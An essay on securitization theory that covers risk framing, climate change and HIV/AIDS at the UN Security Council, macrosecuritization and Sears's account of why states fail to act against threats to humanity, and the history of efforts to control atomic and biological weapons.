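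Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, reject the charge and say that it rests on misquotation. According to them, two of the three longest quotations come from a passage in the 1998 book where they set out an opposing position before distancing themselves from it, and the third, which the article attributes to Wæver, is by the philosopher Marina Sbisà. They also say that their critics misunderstand what the theory means by normal politics, and that the journal should retract the article. The University of Sussex's *Statement by the Department of International Relations* defended Howell and Richter-Montpetit, objecting to attacks on their integrity and to pressure on journals to retract work on race and colonialism.

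If the quotations are wrong, they cannot support the charge. The theory may still take too kind a view of normal politics, and one can say so without calling it racist, as the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale does in the symposium on Floyd's book. She argues that police violence, harsher sentencing and worse health care amount to an existential threat to African Americans, and that courts and elections have failed to remove it. She concludes that extraordinary resistance could be justified under most of Floyd's conditions. If she is right about the threat, returning the issue to ordinary politics would return it to some of the institutions that cause the harm.

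### Treating a danger as a risk

A government can declare an emergency or treat a danger as routine business, but Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) describes a third option, risk framing, which presents a danger as a possible harm that calls for lasting precaution. Some scholars had argued that talk of risk merely extends securitization, by making emergency measures permanent and applying them to dangers that might never materialize. Corry thinks it follows a different logic. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that makes harm possible, so reducing it usually means changing how a society works.

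Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches with ordinary politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use this comparison to classify American texts about AI. The table follows their version.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says | Something will directly harm an object we value | Certain conditions could lead to harm | We can measure and adjust the matter |
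| What it demands | Defence against an outside danger | Better management and more resilience | The greatest benefit, weighed against other goods |
| What it permits | Extraordinary measures, including secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromises with other aims |

Air travel involves threats, risks and ordinary politics. Governments treat hijackers as a threat, so they put armed guards on some flights and keep secret lists of people who may not board. They treat metal fatigue as a risk, which engineers will have to manage for as long as people fly. Engineers build aircraft to be stronger than they need to be, inspect them on a fixed schedule and retire them after a set number of flights. Night flights are a matter for ordinary politics, in which residents bargain with airlines over lost sleep and profits.

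Risk framing suits international cooperation because it needs no enemy. Rival countries can share crash investigation findings about metal fatigue, for example, because neither suspects the other of causing it. Corry's distinction makes risk framing look better suited to slow or uncertain dangers, but precautions cost money every year, and a finance minister may cut them after a long period without accidents.

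The language of risk can also lead to severe policies. As Roe points out, the argument that Iraqi weapons might reach terrorists was about risk, because nobody could say which terrorists or when. Its supporters still used it to justify a war. In De Londras's account of counterterrorism, permanent databases and reporting duties look more like management than emergency action, yet they still restrict people's rights, and nobody can ever announce that the possibility of terrorism has ended.

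### Climate change

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney made an early case against securitizing the environment in a 1990 article. He argued that environmental damage has little in common with military attack. An attacker means to do harm, whereas pollution is usually a by-product of people farming, heating their homes and travelling to work. Armed forces are secretive and trained to defeat opponents, so they are poorly equipped to change how a society produces energy. Deudney also thought that environmental problems were unlikely to cause wars between states. He warned environmentalists against borrowing the emotional force of nationalism, because nationalism would encourage people to put their own country first when the problem required them to consider everyone.

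Wæver agreed and added that people who look for threats abroad may overlook their own contribution to environmental damage. He and Buzan preferred to treat the environment as an economic matter, for instance by making producers and consumers pay for the harm they cause.

Others hoped that treating climate change as an emergency would succeed where diplomacy had failed. *Breaking the Impasse*, a student research paper (Farrell, 2014), sets out the reasoning. Voters in rich countries might accept sacrifices they would otherwise reject, as people did during the Second World War. China, India and other large emitters might come to see climate change as a common danger instead of a dispute about who should pay for past pollution. Farrell found the argument understandable but concluded that securitization was not a reliable way to limit warming.

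The UN Security Council tried the idea with climate change, which the political scientist Nathan Sears counts among the dangers presented as threats to humanity. The Council first debated the subject in April 2007, at Britain's request, and more than fifty countries spoke. Small island states supported the debate, and a representative of the Pacific islands compared their danger to that of peoples threatened by guns and bombs. China and many developing countries objected that the Council was the wrong place. Every country has a seat at the UN climate talks, but the Council has only fifteen members, and five of them can veto its resolutions. The meeting ended without a joint statement. After another debate in 2011, the Council said only that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace.

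In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It contained no limits on emissions. More than a hundred countries sponsored it and twelve members of the Security Council voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained. India argued that climate policy belonged in the climate talks, where developing countries had won recognition that richer ones should do more. The security framing had gained wide support but not the consent of the enabling audience. It also gave opponents a respectable reason to refuse, though Russia, a major exporter of oil and gas, might have found another.

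The agreements that countries did reach came from the climate talks. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, ten years before the first Council debate, rich countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a student essay, blames the weakness of such agreements on securitization, which it says makes states put their national interests first. But countries were arguing over who should pay before the Council debates began, and most already disliked strict enforcement. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was going to miss its target. By 2010, according to Farrell, the world was emitting 45% more carbon dioxide than in 1990. It is hard to show that talk of security helped or harmed the negotiations much.

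Diskaya's *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* (2013) summarizes Floyd's research on the Clinton administration, which in the 1990s presented environmental damage as a security problem and gave the Department of Defense money to deal with it within the armed forces. Floyd concluded that the main beneficiary was the national security establishment, not the American people. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) raises a similar worry that treating climate change as a security issue could justify larger military budgets without addressing the causes of warming.

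Wæver wanted desecuritized issues to return to public debate, but Floyd's research also shows that a government can drop them instead. The next administration, under George W. Bush, stopped treating the environment as a security issue and also took it off the political agenda. Floyd judged this worse, because neither people nor nature gained anything.

Corry explains the absence of emergency measures more simply, arguing that most climate policy was never securitized. Its usual tools are emissions targets, flood defences and limits on warming that work as safety margins. On his account, governments mostly treated climate change as a risk, whatever they said in speeches.

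### HIV/AIDS

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a disease. Al Gore, the American vice-president, chaired the session on AIDS, which was then killing well over a million people a year, most of them in Africa. That July the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1308, which warned that the epidemic might endanger stability and security if unchecked. Its practical requests were modest. The Council wanted peacekeepers trained to prevent infection, and it encouraged governments to offer their troops education, treatment and voluntary, confidential testing.

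In the 2006 article *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, Stefan Elbe, a scholar of health and security, examined the consequences of treating the disease as a security threat. He thought the main benefit was that this framing could bring money and attention from political leaders who had neglected the disease. But he also warned that control might pass from health workers and community groups to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which had the power to override the rights of people with HIV. Governments might supply drugs to soldiers and officials first, and donors might help only where their own interests were at stake. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could also undo years of campaigning to reduce fear of people who had it.

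Elbe did not say that one side outweighed the other. He wanted those who used the security argument to know what harm it might do and to try to limit it. Roe objects that Elbe, like Floyd, assumes a security issue must be treated as a threat to defend against, when a government could also manage the problem or remove its causes.

Annual spending on AIDS in poorer countries did rise, from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2005, according to estimates by UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease. Governments and private donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and a year later President Bush announced a programme worth $15 billion over five years. The timing fits the security argument, but much else changed in those years. Indian manufacturers cut the price of a year's treatment from over $10,000 to a few hundred dollars, so donors could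 save far more lives with the same money. Activists and American churches were also pressing for action, and Bush called his programme "a work of mercy".

Some of the evidence behind the security argument was also weak. Officials often said that African armies had far higher HIV infection rates than civilians and might collapse because of them. Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae examined these claims in 2006 and found little to support them. By then the funding was in place. The security argument may have helped to obtain it, but the reason to spend the money was the number of people dying.

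Armed forces did not take over the response. The Global Fund's board includes voting members from charities and from communities affected by the diseases, and the State Department ran the American programme, with health agencies doing much of the work. Elbe's fears were reasonable, since the resolution put soldiers first, but health ministries, clinics and charities already existed and could use the new money. Climate campaigners had no comparable organizations ready to rebuild the world's energy supply.

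The most useful change in international rules came from trade talks in November 2001, when the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheap copies of patented medicines to protect public health. They also recognized that epidemics such as AIDS could count as national emergencies. African governments and health campaigners had argued for this as a matter of access to medicine, and they obtained an exception to normal commercial rules without naming an enemy state or involving an army.

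None of these agreements required a powerful country to give up much. Donors could pay for treatment abroad and carry on as before at home, and drug companies lost little revenue in countries where few patients could afford their prices. Effective limits on greenhouse gases would have required the largest economies to restrict their own emissions and trust their competitors to do the same. Raising money for AIDS was therefore a much easier test of the security argument than winning agreement on emissions.

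## What changes when the thing to be protected is humanity?

Someone who says that a state is in danger can ask its legislature for particular powers. Humanity has no legislature, treasury or army, so anyone warning of a danger to humanity has to persuade many governments, each of which answers to its own citizens and may regard another government as the greater threat.

### Why nations hold loyalty better

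The Copenhagen School sorts referent objects by size, from individuals, through limited groups such as states and nations, to the whole world. Most securitization concerns the limited groups. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) argues that this is because these groups can easily present one another as threats and have receptive audiences, which individuals and humanity as a whole usually lack.

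Rivalry also strengthens loyalty. People who fear a neighbouring country feel closer to their fellow citizens, and their efforts to protect themselves have the same effect on the neighbours. Humanity as a whole has no rival group to fear in this way. Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat from outside.

Buzan and Wæver had come to think that they had overlooked something between the nation and the world. They called it macrosecuritization. It follows the same rules as other securitization, but the referent object is larger than a state, and the threat gathers many smaller security concerns under it. Whoever attempts it has to make a claim that reaches beyond one country, and they distinguish four kinds:

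- Inclusive universalism: a belief that its followers think would improve life for everyone, such as liberalism, communism or a missionary religion.
- Exclusive universalism: a belief that one group is entitled to dominate the rest, such as Nazism.
- Existing order universalism: a claim that something endangers the institutions all states rely on, such as sovereignty or the world trading system.
- Physical threat universalism: a claim that something endangers people everywhere, such as nuclear war or a warming climate.

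Inclusive and physical threat claims are easy to confuse because people make both in humanity's name. A communist in 1950 hoped to free all of humanity from capitalists, who were themselves part of humanity, while a campaigner against nuclear weapons wanted to save everyone from a physical object.

A shared universal belief does not guarantee unity either. Buzan and Wæver note that liberal democracies readily recognize one another as the same kind of country. Fascist states did not, because each put its own nation at the centre, and communist governments tended to think that they alone represented communism properly. Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969.

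### The Cold War as an organizing threat

In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for $400 million to support Greece and Turkey. The Greek government was fighting communist-led rebels in a civil war with many local causes. Truman described the war as part of a worldwide choice between free institutions and rule by terror, and Congress approved the money in May.

Local leaders learned to use the Cold War for their own ends. Jonas Savimbi, an Angolan rebel, trained in China in the 1960s and borrowed Mao's ideas about guerrilla war. By 1986 he was visiting Reagan at the White House as an anti-communist fighter. His aim, to rule Angola, had not changed. Buzan and Wæver borrow from political theorists the idea that a dominant way of thinking lasts by accommodating and helping smaller projects, without having to control what everyone believes. They call the resulting web of connected fears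 and rivalries a security constellation.

The Cold War was therefore a very successful macrosecuritization, though it protected half of humanity from the other half. Opponents of nuclear weapons attempted another at the same time by presenting the bomb as the threat to everybody, while governments on both sides presented it as protection against the enemy. The campaigners also had less to offer a local ally. Truman could send Greece weapons and money, but they could only ask a government to give up something it relied on.

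### Sears's theory of failure

In his 2022 University of Toronto dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so rarely do enough about dangers that could destroy them all. He called this macrosecuritization failure, which he defined as happening when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to remove or reduce the danger. Sears considered only threats to humanity as a whole, so defending the free world would not count as a success on his terms.

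He considered ten cases, among them the ozone hole, nuclear winter and the loss of species, and studied three in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the ban on biological weapons agreed in 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends on the great powers, because no world body has both the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and the means to act on it. Extraordinary measures become possible if these states agree that the danger is real and comes before their other concerns, but the attempt fails if they are rivals.

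Within each of these states, two descriptions of the same danger compete. In humanity securitization, the technology or process is the threat, everyone needs protection from it, and the remedy is mutual restraint. In national securitization, the threat is another state that might get the technology first or use it better, and the remedy is to stay ahead. The two remedies usually conflict, since a government cannot both give up a weapon and build more of it than anyone else. Sears names three variables that determine which description prevails.

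The first is how stable the distribution of power is. When the ranking of the great powers is settled, a limit on all of them leaves that ranking unchanged. When one of them is catching up, or a new technology might change the order, the leader fears that a limit will give its challenger time to catch up, and the challenger fears being kept in second place permanently. The same problem arose with limits on warships, which did not threaten humanity. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934, as Japan's ambitions in Asia grew, its government gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

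The second variable is how much influence a country's securitizing actors have over its decision-makers. People who warn about a rival often hold office, see secret intelligence and run large budgets, while people who warn about a danger to humanity are more often outsiders. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the world after a nuclear war. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, was meanwhile urging Reagan to develop defences against Soviet missiles, and Reagan announced a missile defence programme that year. When Congress asked the Department of Defense to respond to the research on nuclear winter, the department treated this danger to humanity as another reason to continue with deterrence and the national missile defence programme.

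The third is what leaders believe. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. In November 1985 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Both countries still had enough warheads to destroy each other many times over, so the change was mainly in how the two governments saw the danger and one another. It is hard to say how much Reagan's own beliefs contributed to this change, because Gorbachev had come to power only eight months before the declaration.

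These variables also strengthen one another. When power shifts, officials who distrust a rival have better arguments, and a leader who hears those arguments daily is likely to come to share them. The security dilemma then makes the rival afraid as well. Leaders end up fearing the other state more than the danger they share, which is how Sears explains failure.

### Does the theory explain failure or restate it?

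The claim that the great powers did not act because they did not agree is nearly circular. If the evidence that they agreed is that they signed a treaty, their agreement cannot explain the treaty. Another of Sears's papers adds to the problem by proposing to define a great power as a state that could endanger humanity's survival. Of eight leading states, Sears found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. Under that definition, preventing the catastrophe unsurprisingly requires the great powers' consent, because they are the states that can cause it.

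The three variables make much of the theory testable, because a researcher can look for them before the outcome is known. Economic and military statistics show whether one state is overtaking another. Minutes and diaries show who had the president's attention and what the president feared. But Sears's summary of the theory does not rank the variables by importance. If power is shifting while leaders are frightened of the technology, a reader cannot tell which outcome to expect, and ten cases are unlikely to settle the question. A researcher could too easily decide afterwards that whichever variable fitted the result had mattered most.

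Judging whether a response was "sufficient" is also difficult. Sears sets a higher standard than any of the tests scholars applied to Britain and Iraq, because the measures also have to work. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, but *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) cites an estimate that five billion people could die within two years of a full-scale war between Russia and the United States.

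They also show that the total risk depends heavily on how a small annual risk changes over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or about 63% over a century. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year, the total never goes above about 5%. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find neither assumption believable, because the danger seems to rise and fall with relations between the nuclear powers. Whether an agreement looks sufficient or reckless might depend on which assumption is used, and we can't tell from eighty years without a nuclear war which is closer to the truth.

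Each case would be clearer if split into three questions: whether states accepted a limit, whether they kept to it, and whether the danger declined. Under Sears's definition, a treaty that everyone signed but one party secretly broke, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons, must count as either a success or a failure.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, doubts the theory's central contest between protecting humanity and protecting the nation. Writing about nuclear weapons, he agrees that the two follow different logics, but he thinks humanity's security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own. If a nuclear war destroys a state, its arsenal has not kept it safe. He cites a war game about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties.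 An American or Chinese leader who cared only about their own country could still worry about that result.

If Lewis-Jones is right, campaigners should spend less effort asking governments to put humanity first and more persuading each one that its own country is at risk. But governments already use national survival to justify keeping nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones explains this partly through "ontological security", a state's need for a steady sense of what it is. A country that has long thought of itself as a nuclear power may find disarmament threatening even if it would be safer without the weapons. So an appeal to national interest can support restraint only where leaders think the other side will be restrained too, which means the rivalry that Sears regarded as decisive remains a problem.

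### Can states imagine the end of the world?

Uchaev and Kvartalnov, two scholars at MGIMO University in Moscow, attribute the failure to the system of states itself. To take nuclear war seriously, they argue, people have to accept that human history could end. But sovereign states developed in Europe on the opposite assumption, that time would go on indefinitely and states would always have to compete to survive. Medieval empires could justify ruling over many peoples by pointing to the approaching end of the world, which everyone would face together. Later rulers did not need that idea, and the authorities in absolutist France and early modern England banned prophecies of the end.

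Uchaev and Kvartalnov expect people who accept that humanity could end to want limits on the sovereignty of states. In 1955, for example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists wrote in a manifesto that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But the two scholars expect state officials to look for ways to treat the danger as something the world can live with forever, and call this "eternalizing" it. One way is to deny that the catastrophe would be so bad, as the American strategist Herman Kahn did when he argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and recover. Another is to expect a technical solution, such as Reagan's missile defence.

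The two campaigns they compare fit this pattern fairly well. The 1955 manifesto warned of the end of the human race and questioned sovereignty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped bring about a 2017 treaty banning them, has focused more on their illegality and the suffering they cause, and the treaty leaves the system of states as it is. Two campaigns are not much evidence, though, and the later one may have asked for less because its organizers had seen more ambitious proposals fail.

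*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) gives the same explanation for the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. In both, policymakers interpreted the danger as compatible with humanity surviving indefinitely. On this account, better relations between the great powers would not be enough, because friendly governments would still have reasons to play down a threat that called their independence into question. In Sears's account, by contrast, less rivalry could make agreement possible.

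Sears better explains why some attempts succeed. Sovereign states failed to control atomic energy but agreed to protect the ozone layer, so the state system alone cannot account for the difference. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could answer that saving the ozone layer did not require anyone to contemplate the end of history or give up much independence. But the link between states and the idea of endless time is also weaker than their argument requires, since they acknowledge in a footnote that imperial China, ancient Egypt and pre-Christian Rome ruled as universal empires without expecting the world to end.

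Other reasons for treating a danger as bearable are more ordinary. A minister who will leave office in four years gains little from removing a risk that will probably not materialize before then. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) adds that people disagreed about how dangerous nuclear weapons were when they were new, and that relying on them passes much of the risk to later generations.

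### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), responding to Sears in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what protecting humanity meant if the great powers agreed to do it. In the past, Europeans who spoke of humanity or civilization often left out the people they colonized, whom they classed with nature as savages. Speaking of a single humanity today can also hide that some countries create most of the danger while others are most exposed to it.

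Hobson and Corry mainly worry that people who speak of humanity's "security" would also adopt the habits of national security. States developed those habits, which include secrecy, emergency powers and a division between friends and enemies, to protect their sovereignty. Someone who claims the same powers on behalf of the planet is implicitly claiming to be its sovereign. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a small security elite making decisions for everyone and inequalities between countries deepening.

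The danger grows if the threat is only a possibility, because nobody can ever announce that it is over, as with terrorism. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what it would take to stop a small group from destroying civilization with a cheap future technology. One answer is constant surveillance of the whole world's population, with police ready to intervene before anyone acts. Bostrom presented this as what safety might require under certain assumptions, but it shows how far measures to protect humanity could go.

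The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, gives their worry some historical support. Its preamble begins with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The treaty then allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, with a promise to negotiate about disarmament, and bars all other members from having them. India has always refused to join, calling the arrangement discriminatory. Yet the treaty has probably also kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would otherwise have been. It gave weaker countries a safer world but an inferior legal position, and it is not obvious that they would have been better off without the treaty.

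Western governments have often made this kind of claim. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* describes how, after the Cold War, they pursued a liberal world order and treated their own interests as everybody's. China has made similar claims in different words, and Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) examines how its government has taken up threats to the world since the Cold War began. Vuori regards such claims as bids for major-power status. A state that makes one invites others to follow, and may lose standing if they do not. He also observes that people who present a threat to humanity often hide who is speaking, which gives a narrower interest moral weight.

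China's nuclear policy shows how an appeal to protect humanity can also serve national interests. When China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, its government proposed a summit of all countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons. It said it had built the bomb to break the monopoly of the nuclear powers and promised never to use one first. The proposal may have been sincere, but it also suited China, whose two rivals had thousands of nuclear weapons.

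After September 2001, China presented its campaign against Uyghur separatists in the western region of Xinjiang as part of the global war on terror. In 2002, the United States and the UN Security Council listed a small Uyghur group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organization. As with Savimbi, a larger threat had helped justify a local campaign.

More recently China has begun to propose global causes of its own. Since 2015 Xi Jinping has promoted a "community of a shared future for humankind" at the United Nations, and in 2022 he added a Global Security Initiative. Vuori treats these as possible macrosecuritizations, and links China's growing interest in global governance to its need to protect investments and trade abroad. In March 2018 the UN Human Rights Council voted 28 to 1 to adopt a Chinese resolution calling for such a community. The United States cast the only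 vote against, and its delegate said that the resolution's "feel-good language" was meant to benefit autocratic states.

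## Has the fear of a threat to humanity produced binding limits before?

A treaty that stops a government from making something it wants is a better test of whether appeals to humanity work than a vote for a shared future for humankind, which may change nothing at home. States have accepted binding rules on nuclear weapons, germ weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and people warned of all three in humanity's name. It is harder to show that the warnings produced the rules, because governments usually had other reasons to agree.

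### The attempt to control atomic energy

The United States began its full-scale atomic bomb project in 1942, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first. Some of the earliest warnings about what might follow came from inside the project. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who worked on it, wrote a memorandum in July 1944 that the Nuclear Museum reproduces in part. He warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage unless countries agreed in time to control the new materials.

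Bohr made his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, but they turned it down that September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, they rejected an international agreement, insisted on the utmost secrecy and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

The warning soon had a supporter in the American cabinet. On 25 April 1945, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Harry Truman, who had been president for thirteen days, that within four months the United States would probably have a bomb that could destroy a city. He added that other countries would eventually have the weapon too, and that it might destroy modern civilization (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

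In June a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson a longer argument. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) described a danger to the safety of the United States and the future of every other nation. The group considered how the country might try to protect itself alone. They argued that secrecy would gain only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some of its own. A larger arsenal might tempt an outnumbered enemy to strike first. The group calculated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy 500 square miles of cities. Without an international agreement, they saw no protection except to scatter the country's industry and population.

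To make an offer of restraint believable, Franck's group also suggested exploding the first bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other countries, and then offering to give the weapon up. They argued that nobody would trust a ban proposed by a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning. The government used the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

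After Hiroshima, governments quickly took up the idea of international control of atomic weapons. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the diplomacy that followed. Truman acknowledged in October 1945 that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long and that there was no adequate defence against them. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission in November, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the commission without a dissenting vote and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments.

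The Soviet Union had insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council instead of the General Assembly on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly sided with the United States. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, treats this change as highly substantive, and the veto became one of the main disputes.

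### Ownership instead of inspection

The simplest proposal was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the problem to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The board's leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 concluded that relying only on a promise not to use atomic weapons was unrealistic, and that inspection could not make it safe.

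The consultants say in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they began by looking for a way to make inspection work. But most of the steps in producing fuel for a power station were also steps towards making a bomb, so an inspector who found a country running a fuel plant could not tell what its government would later do with the product.

The consultants proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do harmless work, such as medical research, under licence. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for. The consultants deliberately left out punishments because including them might have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union.

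Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American position. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). His speech has all three parts of a securitizing argument. The threat was world destruction by a weapon against which no adequate defence existed. The point of no return was close, since "to delay may be to die". The way out was the international authority. Baruch claimed to represent the peoples of the world as well as their governments, so his referent object was humanity.

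Baruch added the punishments that the consultants had left out. Offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants would bring swift penalties, and no country could use its veto to escape them. He explained that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left no time for a long debate in the Security Council. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The change would happen in stages, but he gave no dates for them.

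### The deadlock

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to check compliance. The veto would stay. Several other governments had announced their support for Baruch at the same meeting, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith (1946).

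A government could sincerely fear for humanity and still refuse to act first, because either sequence of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own research while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

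American actions that summer gave the Soviet Union more grounds for suspicion. The navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. Congress then banned the sharing of information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The bomb was also becoming harder for the Americans to give up, because the army had sent nearly seven million soldiers home by April 1946 while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe.

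At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued without much purpose. In a directive of November 1948, listed in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Soviet Union still maintained that production quotas were useless until states had prohibited the weapons. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November.

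Wu puts much of the blame on American planning. Officials had estimated that the Soviet Union would need five to twenty-five years to build a bomb, so they believed they could insist on their own terms. The scientists designed a system to be effective, and neither they nor the diplomats did much to find out what the Soviet Union might accept. Stimson had wanted to approach the Soviet government directly and early, but he left office in September 1945.

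Evidence from Moscow suggests that a better offer would also have failed. The historian David Holloway notes in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) that Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved within two days. This may have been a response to criticism more than a concession, since the Americans had been attacking the Soviet position for lacking any inspection, and a Soviet scientific adviser had complained that his own side was conducting a "passive defense".

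Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A diplomat's recollection after so long is weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered a different proposal, though the Soviet crash programme to build the bomb is stronger evidence of what he wanted.

In 1946, fear helped to create the commission and led diplomats to discuss, for the first time, handing a whole industry to an international body. But Wu concludes that awareness of the bomb's power did not give states enough incentive to agree on controls.

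### How the bomb became permanent

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney finds that the idea of reorganizing the world in response to nuclear weapons dominated the debate about them from 1945 to about 1960. It lost influence during most of the Cold War, even as the arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads. He attributes its early popularity partly to a widespread belief that nuclear war would come soon unless the political order changed.

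*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, explains how the chance passed. It draws on a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can still change course easily, but people disagree about how much harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, armies, industries and alliances rely on the technology, and this dependence, called technological lock-in, makes it hard to abandon. When the atomic bomb was new, Truman was only half persuaded that it called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Later leaders understood the danger better but had inherited arsenals and allies who depended on them.

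Walker (2020), who studies how nuclear weapons become embedded in a society, notes that social scientists have several other names for this resistance to change, including entrapment and path dependence. The political scientist Florian Rabitz sees a similar trap in the international regulation of technology generally. Early on, states are uncertain what a technology will do and differ greatly in their ability to exploit it, so they cannot agree on strong rules. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then lock-in has made states less able and willing to depart from existing rules.

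Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, although a war fought with them would be far worse. Voters seldom object to this trade-off. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war might well kill them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. The American sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

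Lock-in has limits, however. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs around 1990. From 1972 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that capped and later cut their nuclear arsenals, although Deudney recounts that much of that system has since broken down. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which it had been developing for a quarter of a century.

### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1975

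The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but countries could still make and store both. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with germ weapons first, in a separate treaty. The same year, thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and members of the US Congress began to ask what the army was doing.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson lobbied Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, for the United States to give up germ weapons. His main argument was that developing them hurt American interests by showing weaker countries how to threaten the United States. It already had nuclear weapons that few others could match, while germ weapons might one day be cheap enough for many countries to make.

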